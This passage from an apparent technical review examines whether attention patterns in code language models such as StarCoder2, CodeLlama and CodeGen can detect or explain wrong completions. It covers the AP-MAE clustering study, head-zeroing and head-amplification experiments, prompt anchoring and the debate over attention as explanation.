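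For each model, the researchers took the largest attention weight between each pair of tokens across all layers and heads, then scored each token by the average weight it received from later tokens. They compared the resulting ranking with how long developers had looked at each part of the code. The rank correlation was 0.23 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, where 1 means identical order. Even the highest of these is weak, since the two rankings share only about 5% of their variation.

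The difference between models again has little to do with accuracy. CodeGen gave correct or partly correct answers in 39.3% of cases and GPT-J in 36.3%, although GPT-J's attention was almost unrelated to that of the developers. (The developers managed almost 70%.)

Paltenghi and colleagues also compared cases in which the human and the model were both right with cases in which both were wrong. For InCoder, human and model attention agreed more when both were right (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). CodeGen and GPT-J showed no significant difference. The InCoder p-value exaggerates the evidence because the researchers compared every developer with every model answer to the same question, so the same answer entered the test several times. The comparison also mixes correctness with difficulty, since questions that both answer correctly are probably easier, and people and models may read easy code more similarly.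 A fairer test for an error detector would compare the model's right and wrong answers to the same question.

Attention was more useful for predicting where a developer would look next. The researchers' measure, follow-up attention, tracks how attention moves from one token to another between successive layers. Its three most likely next lines overlapped by 47% with a developer's, compared with 42.3% for predictions from another developer's session. A tool could use follow-up attention to suggest relevant lines even if the model can't answer the question.

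More recent work trains models on human attention. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) reports that CodeT5, a code model, produced better output after training with eye-tracking data. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, cite earlier findings that models do not naturally share human attention when reading code. They trained a small model's attention weights to match gaze times, and its predictions of where people look correlated with real gaze better than an earlier method's did on all three of their datasets. These gains show that gaze is useful training data, but not that it can be used to test whether a particular completion is correct.

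### Explaining a prediction and correlating with correctness

Kou and colleagues wanted to use attention to explain errors, but researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights can explain anything. The dispute began with two papers on LSTMs, older language models that read text one word at a time, with a single layer of attention on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction.

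A small example illustrates the second finding. Suppose a head reads three tokens with values 2, 1 and 3. The output is 2 if all the weight goes to the first token, and also if the weight is split equally between the other two, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. The two sets of weights fall on entirely different tokens, so neither is the only explanation of the output. Jain and Wallace looked for such alternatives in trained models by shuffling the weights and by searching for weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

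In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that attention correlates weakly with other measures, but rejected Jain and Wallace's argument that attention is not an explanation because different weights can give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and the model only has to combine each review into one number, positive or negative, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights work. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention offers one possible explanation of a prediction, though not the only one.

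They also tested whether the learned weights carry useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They measured F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of positive cases that a classifier finds). On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to give similar predictions with different attention. On a similar task for anaemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals. On three of the six datasets, an LSTM with equal weights was almost as good as one with learned attention, so results on those datasets could not settle the dispute.

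The disagreement has continued with transformers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) largely supports the critics, citing experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews a range of positions, including the view that the answer depends on the task. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the debate to models that generate text. It shifts 16% to 24% of the attention and checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction, which tests cause more directly than comparing two measures of importance.

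Jain and Wallace's findings do not rule out error detectors based on attention. A detector only needs attention weights to differ between right and wrong predictions, for whatever reason, whereas an explanation requires that the weights helped produce the wrong prediction, so changing them should change the outcome. For example, an idle head whose output is close to zero cannot have caused an error directly, but it might be idle more often when the input lacks the information needed for a correct answer.

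Conversely, a model can depend on attention even though its attention pattern is the same in successes and failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when a language model is told not to use a particular word. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These averages over heads could hide differences in individual heads, but as a simple measure they would be useless for detecting failures.

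### Cut-offs and best heads

The results of simple measures can also depend on the researchers' choices. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) criticise two choices in earlier research on whether attention reflects the grammar of code. Those studies linked two tokens if the attention weight between them exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the linked tokens belonged together in the syntax tree that a parser produces for the program. They then reported the attention heads with the best precision.

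Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so at most three weights in a row can exceed 0.3. Anand and colleagues found that this cut-off discarded more than 99.5% of the attention values. The focus on precision made the problem worse by favouring heads that link neighbouring tokens, which nearly always belong together in code unless a line break separates them. In a program with 400 related pairs of tokens, a head that links each token to the next might make 100 links, 90 of them correct. Its precision would be 90%, but it would have found only 22.5% of the pairs. In real models, the heads with the best precision were often ones that linked each token to the next.

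Anand and colleagues instead chose heads by F-score, which combines precision and recall, and found that a cut-off of 0.05 usually gave the highest scores. These settings reversed Wan and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that the last two layers reflect syntax best. The deeper layers of CodeBERT and similar models reflected it less well. Overall, attention captured 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the relations through which values pass from one variable to another.

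This work did not test whether individual predictions were correct. It found that larger models and models trained for specific tasks captured no more of these relations than smaller general ones, although they do better on benchmarks. Anand and colleagues suspect that the larger models rely on memorised code. Null attention may also be part of the reason. Kuo found the most null attention in CodeGPT's deeper layers, and a head that puts most of its weight on the first token has little left for any other relation. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) warns that sinks distort any analysis based on attention weights and recommends filtering them out. For error detection, filtering would also discard any signal in null attention.

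The same problems can affect measures of correctness. Kuo's cut-off of 0.9, taken from earlier research, counts a row with 0.89 of its attention on the first token as having no null attention. Kuo sampled heads at random, which avoided the problem of picking the best ones. If none of CodeGPT's 144 heads had a real link with errors, testing all of them would still produce about seven that pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A head chosen for its good result therefore needs to be tested on new examples, just as a probe does.

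## Can a classifier tell right from wrong completions by their attention patterns?

A classifier can use attention patterns to tell right from wrong completions better than chance, but not well. Null attention and similar measures are based on features of an attention map chosen in advance. Katzy and colleagues instead used software to sort whole maps by their overall shape, then tested whether the shapes predict correctness. Their study of this system, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern – Masked Autoencoder), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026 and is the most direct test so far. On balanced sets of Java completions, the classifiers correctly judged 55% to 70% of StarCoder2's predictions, depending on the kind of completion.

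### Attention maps as images

A masked autoencoder is a neural network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. To do this for photographs, it has to learn regularities such as edges and textures, and its internal description of an image is then useful for other tasks. Katzy and colleagues applied the method to attention maps, treating each map as a greyscale image in which brightness stands for attention weight.

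Each input is a Java file with 3 to 10 tokens removed at a random place, arranged for gap filling and cut to exactly 256 tokens. Each attention map is a grid of 256 by 256 weights, which the autoencoder divides into 64 patches of 32 by 32. Causal masking leaves 28 of these patches empty, so the autoencoder skips them. It hides half of the other 36 and reconstructs the hidden patches from the visible ones.

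The weights need rescaling first, because a few tokens receive most of the attention. If the autoencoder misses a weight of 0.8 by 10%, the squared error is 0.0064. If it misses a weight of 0.008 by half, the squared error is only 0.000016, so training would concentrate on the few large weights. Katzy and colleagues therefore took the natural logarithm of every weight, which turns equal ratios into equal differences. On the new scale, missing a weight by half adds far more to the loss than missing it by 10%, whatever its size. An otherwise identical autoencoder without this step produced corrupted patches, while the version with logarithms restored the main shapes.

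The network consists of a 24-layer transformer encoder, which reads the visible patches, and an 8-layer transformer decoder, which reconstructs the hidden ones. The encoder also processes one extra token that belongs to no patch. This token's final 512-number vector serves as a summary of the map, called an embedding. Sorting maps by shape requires only the encoder.

Katzy and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of the three StarCoder2 models on 72 million attention maps per model, in less than 100 hours of GPU time. As a precaution, they used only maps from correct predictions, because extreme attention values can make training fail and nobody knew whether wrong predictions come with unusual maps.

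### Transfer between model sizes

An attention map's size depends on the length of the input, not on the width of the model's hidden states, so an autoencoder trained on one model's maps can process another's. The table gives the average reconstruction error in thousandths.

| Autoencoder trained on | Maps from 3B model | Maps from 7B model | Maps from 15B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
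| 7B model | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| 15B model | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

When an autoencoder trained on one of the two smaller models is applied to the other's attention maps, the error is 7% to 9% higher than for an autoencoder trained on the right model. The error is 22% to 26% higher when an autoencoder from a smaller model is applied to the largest model's maps, and 35% to 40% higher when the largest model's autoencoder is applied to a smaller model's maps. These differences are probably real, although Katzy and colleagues call the increase minor because it is often within one standard deviation. That standard deviation presumably describes the spread among individual maps, and an average over many maps is much more precise.

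All three models come from one family, so the result may not hold for models of a different design. It also applies only to the autoencoder. The later steps depend on each model's own attention heads, so a new model still needs its own error detector.

### From shapes to a verdict

Katzy and colleagues used ten balanced sets of 10,000 predictions each, one set for each kind of completion, and added 10,000 inputs of random tokens as a control. Each head therefore produced 110,000 attention maps, and the 1,920 heads of the largest model produced 211.2 million.

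The researchers grouped similar maps in two steps. They first used UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions while keeping similar items close together, to shorten each embedding from 512 numbers to 8. They then used HDBSCAN to find clusters, or regions where many points lie close together, without having to set the number of clusters in advance. Both methods normally work with distances between pairs of items, and 211.2 million maps form about 22 quadrillion pairs, so the researchers clustered each head's maps separately, which leaves 1,920 times fewer pairs.

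Each head has its own cluster numbering, so cluster 4 might be a diagonal in one head and a vertical stripe in another. A single prediction by the largest model becomes a list of 1,920 labels, such as "head 1 in cluster 4, head 2 in cluster 1". These labels replace about 63 million attention weights.

The labels go into CatBoost, a program that builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree branches on conditions such as whether a certain head is in cluster 4, and each new tree corrects errors made by the earlier ones. Katzy and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each combination of model and completion type, 30 in all. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the experiment ten times and holds back a different tenth of the examples for testing each time.

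The clustering had already used the test examples, but without their labels, so this probably matters little. Having gaps from the same Java file in both the fitting and test data could matter more, because such gaps may have similar maps and similar outcomes, which could raise the classifier's score. Katzy and colleagues mention no precaution against this, but Voronkova and colleagues do.

### Diagonals, stripes and squares

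Katzy and colleagues inspected examples from the clusters by eye. Some maps have a bright diagonal with fainter parallel bands further away. The diagonal means that tokens mostly attend to the few tokens just before them. They compared these maps to those of an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a file contains `total += price`, such a head would help the model write `price` again after a second `total +=`.

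Other maps have vertical stripes, where a single token receives attention from nearly all later tokens. Null attention is such a stripe at the left edge of the map. Earlier research linked stripes elsewhere to rare words and individual letters. Some maps combine stripes with a diagonal, so one head may do more than one thing.

The most unusual attention maps contain squares with bright diagonals, which recur at different sizes in different heads. Katzy and colleagues knew of no earlier description of these squares. The squares may be related to the "block-sparse" pattern, in which the larger weights also cluster in patches, described in *MInference 1.0* (2024), a method for processing long prompts faster.

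Random tokens produced few recognisable shapes in the attention maps. One map still had a banded diagonal, but the squares were gone, so the researchers suggest that squares may indicate heads doing meaningful computation. But the squares may simply reflect the lines, indentation and repeated phrases of a Java file, which random tokens also lack. The researchers also did not report whether squares are more common in correct predictions than in incorrect ones, which would matter more for detecting errors.

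The banded diagonal that remained under random input probably does not come from an induction head. StarCoder2's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so a random sequence of 256 tokens contains less than one repeated pair on average, which leaves an induction head almost nothing to match.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, offer another explanation for such bands. Many language models, StarCoder2 among them, encode a token's position by rotating two-number pieces of its query and key vectors. The attention score between token t and an earlier token i is then a sum of terms of the form

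‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(φ + (i − t)θ)

where q and k are matching pieces of the query and the key, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the fixed rotation speed of that piece. If a head's queries barely change from one token to the next, and neither do its keys, then the score depends almost entirely on the distance between the two tokens. Pairs at the same distance lie on a diagonal of the map, so the map has diagonals.

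If one piece dominates the sum, its cosine repeats every 2π/θ tokens, and so do the diagonals. With θ = 0.2, a new diagonal would appear about every 31 tokens. With a very small θ, the score for a given key hardly changes as t increases, which produces a vertical stripe. Yang and colleagues worked with Llama and Qwen models, but the same reasoning should apply to StarCoder2. A striking pattern can therefore come mostly from position encoding and carry little information about the code.

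*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* also reports that most heads in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, had either a diagonal pattern or heavy attention on the first token, and that individual heads tended to keep the same pattern for different inputs. A head that always falls in the same cluster doesn't help a classifier tell right completions from wrong ones.

In the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model, most attention heads had only a few clusters. The 7-billion version had many more clusters, especially in its later layers. The 15-billion version had fewer heads with many clusters than the 7-billion one.

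The clusters also depend on which maps the autoencoder encodes as similar. Maps in one cluster can have diagonals that differ in position and brightness, so the method can handle code in a different order. But two maps with the same square motif at different sizes ended up in different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to masked autoencoders in general, which represent an image as a whole rather than as a combination of small shapes.

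### Accuracy by kind of completion

The classifiers were most accurate on end-of-line prediction, with a mean accuracy of just over 70% for the 15-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was between 55% and 60% for identifiers, boolean literals and string literals, about the same as for gaps at random places, with string literals lowest. Numeric literals, closing brackets and the three kinds of operator fell between string literals and line ends.

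Even 55% accuracy is better than chance. Random guessing on 10,000 balanced examples would score between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time, and the results varied little between the ten rounds of cross-validation. But a classifier with 55% accuracy gets only five more predictions in a hundred right than random guessing would.

Classifier accuracy did not correlate with StarCoder2's accuracy across the ten kinds of completion. However, ten kinds are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, because it would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

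Accuracy on identifiers may be low because clustering discards too much information. Suppose a method has two parameters, `price` and `cost`, and the model must write one of them. A head that copies names might attend to `price` in one case and to `cost` in another. The two attention maps would differ only in which column contains the bright spot, and AP-MAE tends to group such maps together. The cluster label would then show that the head copied a name, but not whether it was the right one.

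The method may also give too little importance to the part of the map closest to the prediction. StarCoder2 predicts from the last token, whose row holds 256 of the 32,896 weights on or below the diagonal, or 0.8%. The autoencoder is not trained to reconstruct this row more accurately than any other. Kuo's null attention ratio had a similar weakness. Earlier rows affect the prediction indirectly, through the hidden states that the last token draws on, but many of them correspond to code barely related to the gap.

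### Which heads carry the signal

Katzy and colleagues computed SHAP values to find out which heads the classifiers relied on. SHAP values divide a classifier's output among its features, using a rule from game theory that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a payoff among players. Each feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

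Suppose a classifier uses only heads A and B. It scores a completion's correctness at 50 with no information, 60 given only A's cluster, 55 given only B's, and 70 given both. A adds 10 points if it is included first and 15 if it is included second, so its SHAP value is the average, 12.5. B adds 5 or 10, so its value is 7.5. The two values sum to the 20-point difference between 50 and 70. With 1,920 heads there are far too many orders to try, but for decision trees a faster algorithm gives the same result.

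A head can raise the score in one cluster and lower it in another, and these effects cancel out in an average over all examples. Katzy and colleagues therefore averaged the SHAP values within each cluster and took the largest difference between these averages. A head with averages of +0.2, 0 and −0.1 in its three clusters would have a difference of 0.3.

For end-of-line prediction, a few heads had large differences and nearly all the others were close to zero. The share of heads that mattered was smaller in larger models. The important heads also varied with the kind of completion, and in the 15-billion-parameter model, identifiers, numeric literals and line ends each had their own. Katzy and colleagues take this as a hint that heads become more specialised as models grow, and they later used the SHAP values to choose which heads to zero.

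Some of this sparsity may come from the classifier. If twenty heads carry the same information, a series of decision trees may use two or three of them and leave the rest with SHAP values near zero. Other heads may therefore also differ between right and wrong predictions, even though the classifier needs only a few. The trend with model size has a similar problem, because a classifier with a limited number of branches will leave a larger share of heads unused when it chooses from 1,920 than from 720.

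The measure also favours heads with many clusters, because the largest difference among a hundred averages usually exceeds the largest among three, even if all the differences are noise. Cross-validation tests the whole classifier on new examples, so it protects the accuracy figures against lucky choices of heads, but it does not protect the ranking of individual heads in the same way.

### Why line ends might be easiest

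Katzy and colleagues do not explain why line ends gave the best result, so the explanations here are guesses. The most mundane is that the right token in end-of-line prediction is always a line break, so the model is right whenever it writes one, unless it confuses one line-break token with another. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognising from the attention maps that a line break is coming, without detecting anything about errors. This would not work for identifiers, because knowing which identifier token is coming is not enough to tell whether it is right.

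If this guess is correct, the 70% is less useful than it looks. Anyone who knows that the line should end can check for a line break without attention maps, but in an editor nobody knows this in advance. The classifier also hasn't learned to detect the opposite error, a line break where the programmer would have carried on, because it never occurs in the end-of-line data. The definition of the task is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the classifiers did less well on closing brackets, where only a few tokens can be right either.

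Line breaks may also show up unusually clearly in attention maps. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) found that code models concentrate attention on line-break tokens, and concluded that the models store a compressed version of each line in these tokens. The attention map of a head that attends to earlier line breaks would have a stripe at each one, and it might look different depending on whether the current line is complete.

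Some attention heads in other models measure how much room is left on a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width prose. The model counts the characters in the current line, and certain attention heads compare that count with the width of earlier lines. Each head's query and key match most strongly when the difference falls within a certain range. Several heads with different ranges together give a precise estimate of the space left.

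When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the hidden state that holds the character count, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. If StarCoder2 has heads like these, their attention maps would change as a line approaches its limit. But most Java lines end because a statement is complete rather than because the line is full, so such heads would help mainly with long statements that a programmer has split across lines.

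Some recorded errors at line ends also occur where the programmer's layout was unusual, such as a break in the middle of a long list of arguments. The classifier may recognise such places from the surrounding code and learn that the model's prediction often differs from the original there. If so, a much simpler detector that used only the preceding token might do nearly as well, since a predicted line break is much more likely to be right after a semicolon than after a comma.

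### Warnings in everyday use

Real completions are not half right and half wrong. Suppose that 90% of completions are right and that a detector classifies 70% of each class correctly, roughly the best result in the experiment. (Katzy and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so equal rates for the two classes are an assumption.) This is the outcome for 1,000 completions:

| | Warning | No warning |
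|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong completions | 70 | 30 |
| 900 right completions | 270 | 630 |

The detector gives 340 warnings, of which 70 are justified, so a programmer who checks every warning would look at about four good suggestions for each bad one. At 57% accuracy, which is typical of identifiers and string literals, it would give 444 warnings, of which 57 would be justified. That is about 13%, barely better than the 10% of bad completions a programmer would find by checking at random.

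The detector is more useful for identifying correct completions than wrong ones. Of the 660 completions without a warning, 30 are wrong, an error rate of about 4.5%, compared with 10% for all completions. A code editor could show only the completions without a warning, but it would then withhold 30% of the correct ones.

To catch 70 of the 100 errors with half of its warnings justified, the detector could flag at most 70 of the 900 right completions, so it would have to classify about 92% of them correctly. A stricter threshold would make warnings more reliable, but the detector would miss more errors.

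### Limits of the experiment

The tests cover only Java, which Katzy and colleagues chose partly because it is verbose. Nobody knows whether the classifier would be as accurate on Python, where line breaks and indentation are part of the grammar. Python would be a good test of the end-of-line result because style would have less influence on where lines end.

The fixed length of 256 tokens is a more serious restriction. That is a few dozen lines of code, while editor tools often supply thousands of tokens of context. Some of StarCoder2's errors must have occurred because truncation removed relevant information, such as a variable declaration higher up in the file, and errors with full context may look different. Longer inputs also produce larger attention maps, with 256 times as many cells for 4,096 tokens as for 256. Katzy and colleagues leave varying lengths to future work.

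Training the autoencoder only on correct predictions could have affected the results in either direction. If errors produce shapes absent from its training data, the embeddings may represent those shapes poorly, leaving the classifier with less information. But unfamiliar shapes might also get unusual embeddings and form separate clusters, which would make errors easier to detect. The researchers suggest using this effect directly, with a detector that flags maps that deviate from the normal ones, but they did not test it. Training a second autoencoder on both correct and incorrect predictions would show how much the choice mattered.

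The method also needs a lot of computation for a signal of this strength. The encoder has 101 million parameters and must process 1,920 maps to classify one token from the largest model. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter and token, this takes about twice as much computation as StarCoder2 needs to read the 256 tokens. Encoding only the heads with large SHAP values would reduce the computation, perhaps by a lot, but might make the classifier less accurate. Katzy and colleagues also suggest image models that need less computation, such as convolutional networks, which search an image for small shapes and might recognise the squares at any size.

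They did not compare AP-MAE with any of these simpler models, so we don't know whether the autoencoder itself helps. A convolutional network, or even a few hand-designed numbers for each head, might have reached the same 70%. They also did not compare it with token probability, which the completion model already produces. A classifier based on attention would be worth running only if it predicted correctness better than token probability does, or improved the prediction when combined with it.

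## Do the parts of the model that signal errors also cause them?

Some attention heads push code models towards wrong tokens, but nobody has shown that the heads whose patterns signal errors are the ones that cause them. Researchers have corrected many wrong predictions by switching off or amplifying selected heads. The same changes can also make correct predictions wrong, and several of the gains have simpler explanations.

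A head can signal an error without causing it if the signal and the error have a common cause. For example, if truncation has removed a variable's declaration, a head that would have attended to it may be idle and the model may predict the wrong name. Switching the head off would not restore the declaration. A detector may also rely on incidental differences. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that right and wrong programs can differ in variable names and style as well as in the fault itself.

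An intervention changes one part of the model and keeps the input fixed. If the prediction changes, that part affects it. But a corrected prediction does not prove that the part caused the error, because the change may make the right token more likely everywhere. To help settle this, researchers can apply the same change to other parts of the model and check how it affects predictions that were already right.

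### Switching off heads in StarCoder2

Katzy and colleagues tested attention heads by zeroing them, which removes their contribution to the hidden state while the rest of the model runs as usual. For each kind of completion, they ranked the heads by average SHAP value in the classifier that predicts correctness. They then zeroed the heads with the highest values (linked to right predictions), the lowest values (linked to wrong ones) or values near zero, from one head up to 800 where enough were available. As a further control, they zeroed randomly chosen heads.

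Each condition covered 1,000 predictions that were originally right and 1,000 that were originally wrong. The paper reports the net change, which is the number of wrong predictions corrected minus the number of right ones that became wrong. Zeroing a few heads with extreme SHAP values tended to produce a gain, while zeroing random heads or heads with values near zero led to a gradual decline. The best end-of-line result was a net gain of 271 in the 15-billion-parameter model, which is 13.6% of the 2,000 predictions and the paper's headline figure. For string literals, the best gain was 112, in the 3-billion-parameter model.

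Zeroing too many heads made every prediction wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened for string literals after the researchers zeroed 200 heads with high values or 100 with low values. For line ends, it happened after they zeroed 400 heads with high values or 200 with low values.

The random control shows that the choice of heads matters, but not that SHAP values separate helpful heads from harmful ones. If they did, zeroing the low-value heads would help and zeroing the high-value heads would hurt. For line ends and string literals, zeroing either group helped.

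This may be because a head's positive and negative SHAP values largely cancel out in the average, even if the classifier relies heavily on the head. The published averages reach only about 0.03 in either direction, whereas the differences between a head's clusters reach several tenths. So we can infer little about what a head does from whether its average is slightly above or below zero.

Katzy and colleagues tried many numbers of heads, reported the best result, and describe no separate data for choosing the number. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the gain, though probably not by much here. Over 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong predictions, the random error in the net change has a standard deviation of at most about 22, so luck alone would not produce a net change of 271 or even 112. The harder problem for an editor tool is that the best heads depend on the kind of completion,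 which is unknown before the model makes its prediction.

The gain also depends on the balanced set. Katzy and colleagues report only a net gain of 271, which could come from very different numbers of corrected and lost predictions. The table shows what several of these combinations would mean for a model that starts out 90% accurate.

| Right predictions lost, per 1,000 | Wrong predictions corrected, per 1,000 | Accuracy on the balanced set | Accuracy starting from 90% |
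|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 271 | 63.6% | 92.7% |
| 34 | 305 | 63.6% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 371 | 63.6% | 84.7% |
| 200 | 471 | 63.6% | 76.7% |

At 90% accuracy, the intervention does harm as soon as it spoils more than about 3.4% of right predictions.

Another weakness of the end-of-line gain is that the right token in that test is always a line break, so any change that makes line breaks more likely will correct errors and introduce few new ones. A model that wrote only line breaks would score a net gain of 1,000. The zeroed heads may simply have made the model more likely to continue the line. If so, removing them would also produce unwanted line breaks elsewhere. Zeroing the same heads at places where the line continues would show whether this happens.

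### Heads that count brackets

Closing brackets offer a cleaner test, because the code determines the right number. Miller and colleagues applied CodeLlama-7B's output layer to the hidden state after each of its 32 layers (a method called the logit lens) as it completed their 168 Python lines, to see when the right token ranked first. For two closing brackets, the right token typically entered the top ten at layer 18 and ranked first from layer 25. For three or four, it ranked first only in the final layers.

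They also calculated how much each head directly added to the score of the right token compared with a token that had one bracket fewer. Two heads stood out, head 0 in layer 30 and head 24 in layer 27. Both attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open, so both seem to track how many brackets are missing. The layer-30 head then favours the right number, but the layer-27 head always favours two brackets, which helps when two are missing and hurts when three or four are. Heads with nearly identical attention patterns can therefore have opposite effects on the answer, and a detector that used only those patterns could not tell these two heads apart.

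Miller and colleagues did not switch off the misleading layer-27 head, leaving that test to future work. Their calculation covers what a head adds directly to the final scores, but this head also affects the answer through the four layers above it. CodeLlama got most of the prompts right despite the head's push toward wrong answers and failed only on deeply nested ones, so the head may not have caused the failures.

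In *Failure by Interference*, members of the same team (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) went on to intervene in models. They studied seven models on lines such as `print(str(str(454`, with 150 test prompts for each number of missing brackets. All seven were almost always correct when one or two brackets were missing. The table gives their accuracy on the harder cases.

| Model | Three brackets (%) | Four brackets (%) |
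|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100 | 83 |

The researchers checked which of the four possible bracket tokens each head favoured on its own. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate for one number of brackets, six for two numbers, and only one for all four. This was again head 0 in layer 30, which was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. Most other heads that raised the right token's score also raised the scores of wrong ones.

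Rai and colleagues then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. They ranked the heads on training prompts, chose the factor on a second set and measured accuracy on a third. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three-bracket and four-bracket tasks. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on all tasks, except GPT-2 Small on the four-bracket task. Amplifying feed-forward neurons had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

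Amplifying 20 heads had little effect on ordinary programming. CodeLlama solved one fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems, Pythia one more and Llama 2 nine more. But the choice of heads mattered a great deal. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying five more heads that contribute to the task at earlier tokens cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

The test prompts limit what these figures show. Within each task, the prompts differ only in a three-digit number, so testing 150 of them is close to testing one prompt 150 times. That may be why so many scores are near 0% or 100%. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data may exaggerate the benefit.

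### Competing circuits or a simpler cause

Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads improves accuracy by ending competition between circuits, which are groups of components that each carry out a task. On this account, accuracy would collapse once the last working circuit was cut. Rai and colleagues similarly conclude that models fail because faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones.

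The bracket experiments support the idea that a model can hold several routes to an answer. In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. But amplification cannot show what had outweighed the reliable heads. Suppose reliable heads add 3 points to the score of the correct token, `))))`, and everything else adds 4 points to `)))`. Multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.5 raises their contribution to 4.5, so the model picks the correct token. This would happen whether the 4 points came from faulty heads or from a general preference for more common tokens. Switching off the faulty heads would test more directly whether they cause errors.

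For StarCoder2, the simpler explanations seem at least as likely. A higher probability of writing line breaks could account for much of the end-of-line gain, though not for the smaller gain on string literals. General damage could account for the collapse, since 400 heads are more than half of those in the smallest model. Removing random heads did less harm, so the selected heads must matter more than most, but the model may need them for any prediction. End-of-line completion may survive more removals because line breaks are so common that even a badly damaged model sometimes writes one. Zeroing the string-literal heads during other kinds of completion would show whether they belong to a circuit for string literals.

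### Strengthening the influence of the prompt

In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang tried to counter the fall in attention to the task description as a program grows longer. Their method leaves the attention weights alone and changes the output scores. The model runs once with the full prompt and once with neutral tokens in place of the description, and the two sets of scores are combined as

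masked score + ω × (full score − masked score)

With ω = 1 the result is the ordinary score, and a larger ω increases the effect of the description. For example, if token A scores 4.0 with the description and 2.0 without it, while token B scores 4.2 either way, the model would normally write B. With ω = 1.25, A's score rises to 4.5, so the model writes A instead.

The largest gain was 12.9 percentage points, from 75.6% to 88.5%, for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval. In that experiment, the method ran only after the model's first program had failed the tests, so it could not break a working program. When Tian and Zhang applied it to every task, the gain was 7.6 points. The difference implies that the method repaired about half of the failed programs but broke about 7% of the working ones. Across six models, the average gain on HumanEval without the help of tests was 4.7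 points.

These gains show that some programs fail because the description has too little influence on the output, but they do not show that low attention weights are the reason. Tian and Zhang point to larger gains on long prompts, 11.7 points compared with 1.1 on short ones. Long prompts leave more errors to correct, but the gain is also larger as a share of failures (about 17% compared with 4%). However, the theory is that attention shifts to the code the model has already written, and a long prompt doesn't necessarily lead to a long program.

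Two comparisons in the paper count against a simple explanation based on attention. Strengthening only the words that programmers had marked as essential in Kou and colleagues' data raised HumanEval scores by 3.66 points, while strengthening the whole description raised them by 5.48. PASTA, which does edit attention weights inside the model, raised HumanEval scores in three older models by only 1.2 points, or about two problems, compared with 7.3 points for prompt anchoring. PASTA may have edited poorly chosen attention heads, so the second comparison is not decisive.

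*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) examined attention more directly, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model predicting the output of obfuscated programs (rewritten to be hard to read). When the model was right, many heads shifted attention from the instructions to the code, and steering concentrated this shift in particular heads. The pattern was largely absent when the model was wrong. Because this comparison sorts cases by outcome, it again shows only a correlation. Easier programs might produce both the shift and the right answer.

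### Features of correctness

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) intervened on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, using Python problems from MBPP. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the space of hidden states, so researchers can add or remove it.

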